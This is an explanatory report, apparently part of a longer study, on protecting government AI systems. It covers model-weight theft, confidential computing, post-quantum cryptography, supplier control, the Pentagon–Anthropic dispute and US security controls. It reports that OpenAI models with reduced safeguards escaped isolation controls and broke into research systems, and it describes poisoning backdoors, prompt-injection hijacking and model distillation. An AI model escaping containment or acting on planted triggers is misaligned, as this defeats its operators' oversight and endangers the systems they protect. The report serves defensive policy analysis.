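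Attackers often need only a stolen password to break into a company's systems. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. The post is an argument for slowing AI development, and getting into a company's accounts is not the same as getting its model weights. But a foreign intelligence service has far more people and time than a small company like Hacktron.

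Attackers can also get in through software flaws. Over about ten years, researchers reported almost 30,000 flaws of the most serious grade, which often let an outsider take control of a machine. A fix works only once it is installed. RAND gives the example of the password manager LastPass. The attack began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in a media program that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Software that hosts AI models also has flaws, and in some cases a carefully written prompt can make the server run an attacker's commands.

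An attacker with physical access can bypass many digital defences. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and specialists can sometimes recover data from the faint radio signals that equipment gives off. Armies also take computers to places where the enemy may capture them. An army that puts a vision model on its drones has to assume that the enemy will eventually shoot one down and open it.

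Almost all the experts RAND interviewed were worried about insiders. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. He did not need to break in, so an intruder alarm would not have detected him.

In distillation, a thief copies a model without obtaining its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to give similar answers. At the running cost RAND cites, producing a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $5,000. The copy is usually weaker than the original, particularly on subjects the questions did not cover. The experts agreed that nobody really knew how well this and other AI-specific attacks would work.

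A model's owner can make copying harder by limiting how many questions each account may ask and by withholding token probabilities. Thieves can get around the limit by opening more accounts. Outsiders have no accounts on a classified system, so the danger there comes from insiders and from intruders using insiders' passwords. A copy trained on such a system's answers would also learn any secrets in them.

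### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it and includes all the measures of the lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Login with a second proof of identity, access logs |
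| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
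| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the measures in level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

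Companies still seem well short of it. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from December 2026, in which two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. This evidence is thin, but the two accounts are consistent, and the companies appear to have made little progress in 18 months.

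The theft of models from AI companies matters to governments because they buy those models. An agency can keep its own copy on a top secret network, but the supplier has other copies elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service that steals one of those can practise prompt injection on a model closely related to the agency's, although it does not get the agency's reports. In section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, Congress called for a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. For now, an agency would be wise to assume that a capable enemy can study the model it bought.

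### Limiting who and what can get out

The first step in protecting a model's weights is to find every copy and move them all to a few closely monitored machines. One forgotten copy on a laptop can defeat the other protections. The owner then decides who may use the weights and who may copy them. Very few people need to make copies. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unworkable or unnecessary.

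Separation of duties means that no single person can complete a dangerous action. For example, one engineer requests a copy of the weights, a second approves the request, and a third holds the key that decrypts the file. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit all three or steal all three accounts. This slows work down, and people under pressure tend to share passwords to avoid the delay.

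A network with no outside connection gives a remote attacker no direct way in. If some connection is essential, hardware can limit how fast data leaves. If a model's weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the line carries at most 100,000 bytes a second, which is enough to send text answers to several hundred people at once, copying the weights out would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days of using the whole line. RAND found that experts disagreed strongly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective. The limits don't protect short secrets in a state's stored data, such as an informant's name, which takes up only about 20 bytes.

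Isolated networks have also failed. Staff still have to bring in updates and new data, and an attacker can hide something in them. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended targets that attackers have breached. The model may be a danger too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes security tests in which OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thiergart had already argued that owners should treat a capable model as a possible insider threat.

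### Encryption, including during processing

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk by scrambling them with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles them. Someone who steals the disk cannot read the files without also stealing the key, so owners keep keys in a separate device. Encryption in transit protects data moving between two computers, which first agree on a key and then use it to scramble everything they send.

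Neither method protects a model while it runs. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights and the user's prompt before it can calculate anything, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read both from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. In a typical arrangement:

1. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip.
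2. It calculates a hash of the software in that area and signs the hash with another secret key, which the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If both are right, the server sends the key for the weights directly into the protected area.
5. The chip decrypts the weights and the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

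With confidential computing, the administrator of the machine never sees the weights or the prompt, so an agency could in principle use a data centre without trusting everyone who works there. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use.

Confidential computing has several known weaknesses. An attestation proves that the approved software is running, but that software may have a flaw that lets an attacker in. An attacker can also learn something from outside the protected area by measuring, for example, how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Level 5 therefore requires a model to take the same time to produce every answer.

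Physical access is the most serious problem. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 placed between a server's memory and its processor. The processors they tested always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can fake a protected area, and the owner's server will send the weights to it. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that they do not design this protection to withstand physical attacks.

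Confidential computing works better against a hacker in another country than against a dishonest technician in the server room. It gives an army only limited protection if its equipment is captured. It does not stop distillation or the use of a stolen password, because in both cases the system is answering what looks like a legitimate user.

### Why encryption has to be renewed

Two computers that have never communicated can't start with a shared secret key, so they use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. RSA, one of the oldest such methods, uses multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and for a number with hundreds of digits it takes an impractical amount of computing. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor such a number quickly.

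No existing quantum computer can break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size today. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with the method that would be used to break RSA. But the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a 2,048-bit key fell from about 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025.

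An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The NSA calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and says adversaries are already doing it. If an agency uses vulnerable encryption in 2029 to send a message about an informant who needs protection for 30 years, the message is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2059. A model stolen today will be obsolete long before then, but any secret reports it has memorised will still be sensitive.

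The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems thought to be hard for quantum computers too. On 1 October 2026 the NSA announced measures to help owners of national security systems switch. New commercial systems must support the new algorithms from 2027, and agencies are to phase out old systems that can't by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order from earlier in the year also moved the deadline for the federal government as a whole from 2035 to 2030.

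NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls the move to post-quantum algorithms one of the largest and most complex migrations in computing history, although the new algorithms often run on existing hardware. It also warns of forged signatures. An attacker who could forge them could alter training data and re-sign it, and the provenance record would not reveal the change.

### The 896-bit record

Ordinary computers are also getting better at factoring. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the calculation ran on idle graphics processors. The previous record, 862 bits, had lasted 16 days.

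*Is RSA broken?* attributes these records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The best published method for such numbers on ordinary computers takes roughly this many steps to factor a number N:

steps ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much. These figures are rough because the formula does not account for differences in hardware and programming.

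A rich government could do thirty times the work that the record took, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have since reduced the cost further. A foreign service that recorded messages protected by 1,024-bit keys years ago may therefore soon be able to read them. The record gives no reason to think that anyone can break a 2,048-bit key this way.

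### The disclosures of December 2026

Encryption protects stored data only until somebody finds a better way to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to other algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

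They did not name the weakened algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would take. But they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests that they take the problem seriously.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some comments from outsiders, who have had to guess at the rest. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might be adequate for a while longer. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he received a briefing, advises people to assume both are affected.

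There is some doubt about the new algorithms too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards a few days earlier, which independent cryptographers consider impractical. According to Otto, the company is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of these standards over the long run. Agencies should still switch, because the problem with the old methods is more urgent, but they should build systems that let them replace an algorithm again without replacing the equipment.

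None of these announcements shows that anyone has decrypted a state's files. Stored files are usually encrypted with a single shared key, and AES, the most common algorithm of this kind, has resisted attack so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a weakened form of AES that real systems don't use. On 2 December the NSA advised listing and replacing public-key algorithms, so the undisclosed weaknesses are probably in those algorithms. An archive encrypted with a shared key is still exposed if its owner protected that key with a public-key method, as many backup systems do. The NSA also designs secret algorithms for some of the most sensitive systems, and outsiders can't judge how safe those are.

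Messages recorded by a foreign service are in more danger than stored files, because the computers that exchanged them usually agreed on encryption keys by public-key methods. An agency can re-encrypt its own archive with better algorithms, but it can't re-encrypt the foreign service's copies. It can only work out what those messages contained and act as if the service will one day read them, for instance by moving an informant abroad.

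## Commercial models, personal data and dependence on suppliers

Most governments that want a language model buy one from a company that built it for the public. These governments did not choose the training data and rely on the company for the next version. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that such models may be impossible to make secure enough for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

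They thought policymakers were focusing on the wrong risks. Most proposals aimed to stop AI from helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, either by regulating models trained with a lot of computing power or by keeping model weights secret. Almost no model exceeded the computing threshold in the US rules of the time (10²⁶ operations), and armies were already using models below it for surveillance and targeting.

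### The argument for keeping them apart

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies train foundation models on personal data, which they copy from the web or buy from data brokers, firms that collect and sell it.
2. The same data is useful for watching people and choosing targets.
3. Adversaries can use the same models, because they are on public sale, or can extract the data by studying the models' answers.
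4. A military that adopts such a model gives attackers new ways in, because nobody can trace all the data and labour that went into it.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that states may have to keep both military systems and personal data apart from commercial foundation models.

### How the premises hold up

The web text used to train AI models is full of names, biographies and arguments between neighbours, and developers can't remove all of this personal data without losing much of what makes the text useful. Training with differential privacy would limit what a model reveals, but it makes the model much less capable.

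To support the second premise, the paper cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli targeting systems that rely on personal data and that it links to a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. It acknowledges that none of them is a foundation model. A closer example is a pair of camera glasses that identified strangers. A face-search service found web pages showing a stranger's face, and a language model used those pages to work out the person's name and job.

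But in that example the model read personal data supplied by the search service. The model would have worked as well if its developer had removed every name from the training data. The greater danger is probably that a model makes it quick to use personal data collected by someone other than the model's developer. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each of a million people's messages would need more than 90 working years. At the running cost RAND cited in 2024, a model could read 1,000 tokens about each person for less than $5,000 in total. Governments can get messages and location records by interception or from brokers, so removing personal data from the training data would do little to prevent this use.

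The third premise is right that adversaries can use a model that anyone can rent, but its claim that they can extract personal data from the model is weaker. Cooper and colleagues could extract very few of the Wikipedia passages they tried. Memorisation increases with repetition, so a general whose biography appears on thousands of pages is more exposed than a private citizen mentioned on one, though a search engine would also find the general's biography.

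Khlaaf and colleagues also call the debate about keeping weights secret futile, because attackers can copy a model by studying its answers. This goes too far, because copies made this way are usually weaker, so a thief still has good reason to want the weights. One of the works they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, concerns only part of a model, which is much less useful than the whole.

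The fourth premise has gained the most support since 2024, though mostly from experiments. Souly and colleagues needed very few poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, and competitors in a public contest hijacked agents running on every model they attacked. Khlaaf and colleagues describe another route that has had less attention. Companies pay people to score a model's answers and train the model towards the higher-scoring ones, so an adversary could bribe or recruit some of the scorers. The paper gives no example of this happening.

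The claim that attackers can always construct an attack that works on every existing model is overstated. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted the fixed set of attacks in the CaMeL tests.

### Replies to the argument

A military could instead build its own foundation model. Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to look into this, but they doubt it would be enough, since such a model would still make mistakes and could still leak data through its answers. They don't discuss the practical problem of finding enough training text. Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens to train a model of only 13 billion parameters. Few armies have that much text of their own, so most would have to add text from the web, which could contain poisoned data.

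A purpose-built model may also be weaker and arrive later. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that the US government cannot build better models than the leading companies. This is a good argument against purpose-built general assistants, but a weaker one against models for narrow tasks such as recognising vehicles. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a smaller model trained on the right pictures can do better at such tasks than a general one.

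Governments can also run a commercial model on an isolated network. This keeps their questions away from the company and prevents outsiders from querying the military's copy. It does not protect against a backdoor already in the weights or hostile instructions in a document that an analyst loads. An adversary can also practise attacks on the public version.

Another reply is that restricting American models denies adversaries little because they train their own anyway. That is probably true of China, but not of a militia that could never afford to train one. The reply also does not affect the fourth premise, because a backdoor in an American targeting system would be just as dangerous however many models China had.

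The argument is therefore most persuasive for systems that help choose targets, where a hidden fault could kill people, and much weaker as a reason to stop staff from drafting travel policies with a commercial model.

### What a supplier controls after delivery

How much a supplier can do to a model in service depends mostly on whose computers it runs on.

| | On the supplier's servers | On a network the government controls |
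|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the model | The supplier, at any time | The government, which can test the new version first |
| Who can block requests | The supplier, with filters around the model | The government, though refusals trained into the weights remain |
| Who can switch it off | The supplier | The government |
| Who can read the prompts | Usually the supplier, within the limits of the contract | The government and any contractor that runs the network |
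| What the government can inspect | The model's answers | The answers and, if the contract allows, the weights |

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed account of the second arrangement. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security customers. Anthropic hands over the model, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot open, change or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. One safeguard scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests. The government did not dispute that Anthropic lacks access to deployed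 models.

The same order describes the result of a less careful arrangement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests malice. But an agency that needed an answer during an epidemic would have had to wait for the company to act.

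A government that runs a model on its own network still faces limits it did not set. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are in the weights. The model also keeps any mistakes it learned in training. Because of data drift, the government will eventually need a newer model from a supplier.

A state can inspect much less of an AI model it buys than of a rifle. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions and compare its answers with those of people or earlier models, as the Pentagon does with Claude. They will catch poor performance but probably miss a backdoor, and detectors that scan the weights are unreliable. Testers would learn more from the training data, but suppliers rarely hand it over, and no team could read hundreds of billions of tokens.

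### Bills of materials and signed models

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. For an AI system, it would list the foundation model and its version, the datasets used for fine-tuning, the software libraries, and the supplier of each, ideally with a hash of every file. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and data.

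Such a list is most useful when somebody discovers a fault. If a public image collection turns out to contain poisoned data, an agency with good lists can find every system trained on it in an afternoon. Without them, it has to ask its contractors, who have to ask their own. But the list depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. An entry reading "web text, 2025" is of little help, and the list won't identify the people who scored the model's answers.

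Model signing adds a digital signature, like those used for training data, to the file of weights, so the agency's software can reject a file that somebody altered in transit.

A supplier's signature on a model can't protect an agency from the supplier, which can sign a changed model as easily as the original. The agency can add its own signature once the model has passed its tests, and set its computers to run only files that carry both signatures. The supplier could then offer an update but not install it. Neither signature shows that the model is free of backdoors.

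Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to require traceability, as they already do for other military equipment. This means keeping a record of every item used in development, from its source onwards. Bills of materials and signatures provide part of this record, but they don't cover the origins of the web text on which models are first trained, and nobody can now establish who wrote all of it.

### NSPM-11 and the "kill switch"

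In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), an order to adopt AI faster. In a clause on supplier control, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

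The clause covers what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. The agencies are to achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means", and the other means will probably matter more. A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model and punish it for doing so, but the supplier can still switch the model off if it runs on the supplier's servers. Moving the model to a government network removes that ability. Keeping adversaries from being able to degrade a system is much harder, since any foreign service that can get the model to read a hostile document has some ability to do so.

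The clause also covers only systems already in use, so a company with no access to its old model can still decline to sell the next one. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 tries to reduce that risk by telling agencies to use many suppliers and to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A second supplier helps only if the agency has already tested that supplier's model on the same work. Otherwise staff would have to switch in the middle of an operation to a model whose mistakes they don't know.

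### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

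On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for those that needed time to replace them, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the supply-chain risk designation on 3 March. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to adversary governments.

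Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also objected that the company's terms gave it a veto over operations. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials phone the company for permission when they needed an exception.

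Anthropic replied that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the first, section 3252 of Title 10, on 27 August. By then the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She found that the designation was unlawful and that the government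 had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act's definition of a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. By two votes to one, the judges held that this does not require bad intent. Their ruling, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), was based on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in operations. Judge Karen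 Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now make any contractor a risk.

Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can't rely on section 3252 but can keep excluding Anthropic under the other law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

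The evidence in the California case does not support the fear that Anthropic could switch off a Claude model running on a classified network. The government has a better argument about the models it does not have yet. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or at the one "everyone knows they will need three months from now" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A military that plans around steady improvement depends on its supplier's future decisions as well as on the models it has already delivered. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders can't plan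 around.

Restrictions that a company states openly are easier to plan around than hidden ones, because the buyer can choose another supplier before signing. If suppliers conclude that stating a limit may get them blacklisted, some may not disclose which tasks their models do badly. The Pentagon would then have fewer open disputes with suppliers, but it would discover more of the models' limits only when using them in the field.

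The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Breaking Defense reported that NSPM-11 allowed a waiver in June for Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the NSA was using.

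Excluding a supplier also doesn't keep its work out of government systems. Government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. If the government really feared sabotage by Anthropic, this would be a large gap, because a few bad lines are easy to miss in a million lines of code. The Pentagon could close the gap by giving contractors separate instructions.

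### The ban on Chinese and other foreign AI

In Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to bar AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by the hedge fund behind it, High-Flyer, from its systems and devices. The section also covers other AI developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it restricts what contractors may use in their work for the Pentagon. The department can make exceptions, for example for research and testing.

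The case for banning a chatbot that runs on servers in China is simple, because every question would go to a company that the Chinese government can order to hand it over. But anyone can download the weights of some Chinese models and run them on an isolated network, where no prompt would reach China. The remaining danger is a backdoor. Testers can't reliably find one, so it makes sense to refuse models from a state with a strong motive to plant one. Country of origin is still only a rough guide, because a Chinese intelligence service could also plant poisoned documents where American developers will collect them.

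The ban is also hard to enforce further down the supply chain. A small American company could download DeepSeek's weights, fine-tune them on military manuals and sell the result under a new name. A contractor who buys it may not know where it came from. An accurate bill of materials would reveal the origin, and an examiner could compare the weights with DeepSeek's. But if the company had instead trained an American model on a million of DeepSeek's answers, the product would contain no DeepSeek files to find, though it could still have picked up some of DeepSeek's behaviour.

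## How US security standards are applied to an AI system

Before an American agency can use an AI system on a classified network, a senior official must formally accept the risk that the engineers could not remove. This acceptance is called the authorisation to operate. The official reviews the system's security controls (specific safeguards such as an integrity check or an access rule) and the evidence that they work.

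### Who sets the rules

Most of the controls come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Its catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements in 20 families. Each control has a short code, such as AC-6 for least privilege.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) adapts this catalogue for national security systems. President Trump re-established the committee on 12 June 2026 in the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a memorandum known as NSPM-12. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. NIST's standards are now the minimum for national security systems "unless the CNSS provides otherwise", so the committee can lower a NIST requirement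 as well as raise it. Agencies must follow whatever the committee issues.

The NSA's director also serves as National Manager for national security systems. If intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack one of these systems, the director can order the agency that runs it to take any lawful action, which could include switching off an AI model.

Departments then apply the rules to their own systems. According to DoD, an October 2023 memo requires every Pentagon organisation to choose its controls from the CNSS version, whether or not the system is a national security system. GenAI.mil's unclear status therefore matters less than it would in a civilian agency, where the rules depend on whether a system meets that definition. In NSPM-12, the White House told the CNSS to set up a working group to determine which civilian systems count as national security systems. Every agency must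 also update a list of its national security systems each year.

The committee's own rules may soon change. It had 90 days to review all its existing policies and another 90 to cancel or harmonise those it selected, a period that ends around 9 December 2026.

### Rating the system and choosing controls

Suppose a military intelligence office wants an assistant for its 800 analysts on a Secret network. The assistant would search two million reports and summarise what it finds. It would run a company's foundation model on government servers, use retrieval instead of fine-tuning, and have no tool for sending anything out.

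The office starts by rating how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's scale runs from low (limited harm) through moderate (serious) to high (severe or catastrophic). The office rates confidentiality high because an enemy could use the reports to find the people who supplied them. It rates integrity moderate because its analysts have to read the original reports before relying on a summary, and availability low because they can search by hand for a day or two if the system is down.

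For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. Under that rule, the office might have to pay for a standby site to protect a service it can do without. The CNSS keeps the ratings separate, so there are 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3), each with its own starting list of controls, called a baseline.

The ratings are judgements, and an AI assistant makes them harder to make because it produces new information with every answer. DoD wants security staff, data owners and classification officials to discuss early whether individually harmless documents could together reveal a secret.

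The office then looks for controls that matter particularly for AI. DoD wrote its tailoring guide, last revised in July 2025, for this purpose. The guide's threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit organisation MITRE, and its tables match them with controls for each stage of a system's life. Separate columns cover the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, storage and software that host it. For models in development, DoD gives these five controls as examples:

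| Control | General requirement | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity of software and information | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes | The server compares the hash of the weights with the approved one whenever it loads the model |
| SA-11(1), static code analysis | Search the code for flaws without running it | A scanner reads the search program and the software that loads the model |
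| SR-8, notification agreements | Have suppliers agree to report compromises | The model's developer must tell the office if somebody steals the weights or poisons the training data |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Study the logs for signs of misuse | A reviewer looks for an analyst whose assistant opens files unrelated to her work |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch for attacks and unauthorised use | Software raises an alarm if queries surge or the answers change abruptly |

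The guide's full tables also contain some less obvious controls, such as SI-20, or tainting, which means planting data that will reveal a theft. The office could put a report about an invented ship in the document store, and if a foreign navy starts looking for the ship, the store has leaked. But the assistant might retrieve that report and present the ship as real, so the search program would have to skip it when answering analysts.

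Other entries are too general to help much. For models in development, DoD lists all 33 enhancements to NIST's control on secure design, including "reduced complexity" and "clear abstraction", without explaining how to apply them to a file of weights.

The office then tailors the baseline, dropping controls that don't fit and adding others. It can drop rules on wireless access if the server room has no wireless equipment. A filter on the assistant's answers (SI-15) is worth adding if the baseline lacks it. The office records every departure from the baseline in its security plan so that the authorising official can see what is missing. It enters any risk this leaves open in a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of faults to fix.

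### Full approval for the servers, a lighter check for the model

The infrastructure layer goes through the whole process and receives the authorisation to operate. The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only and gets no authorisation of its own. DoD describes roughly this sequence:

1. Engineers scan the servers and fix any high or critical flaws.
2. They test the model again, because a change to the servers can affect how it runs.
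3. The team collects evidence about the model: who supplied it, how it was trained, what software it contains, and how it did in scans and security tests.
4. An assessor reviews this evidence together with the evidence about the servers.
5. The authorising official approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses.

If the engineers can't fix a serious flaw in time, the official can still approve the system but must justify the decision in writing. The office also needs a written agreement for each connection to another system, partly so that defenders don't mistake the assistant's searches for an intruder's.

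The split makes sense because one group of servers can host many models, and a team that had to repeat the whole process for each new model would always be using old ones. DoD says adding a model to an approved system typically won't require a new authorisation, although the official can demand one and should if the risk has changed.

But the model determines most of what the assistant does, so replacing it would change nearly everything an office's analysts see, while the authorised part stayed the same. The new model could have a backdoor, or refuse requests that the old one answered. The lighter procedure covers the model even though testers understand it less than any other part of the system.

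After approval, the office has to monitor the system. DoD requires a review of the system's controls at least once a year and calls for a code scan whenever the office adds a model. Staff should also watch for unexpected behaviour, large volumes of junk input, and queries that an attacker sends only to make monitoring expensive. However, an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring at all, with a written justification.

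A new use can change a system's risk even if the software stays the same. Suppose that six months later, targeting staff begin using the assistant's summaries to decide what to strike. A false summary could now kill people, so the office should raise the assistant's integrity rating from moderate to high. The higher rating brings in more controls and probably calls for a new authorisation. The office will make these changes only if someone notices that the targeting staff have started using the system.

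### What the tailoring guide leaves open

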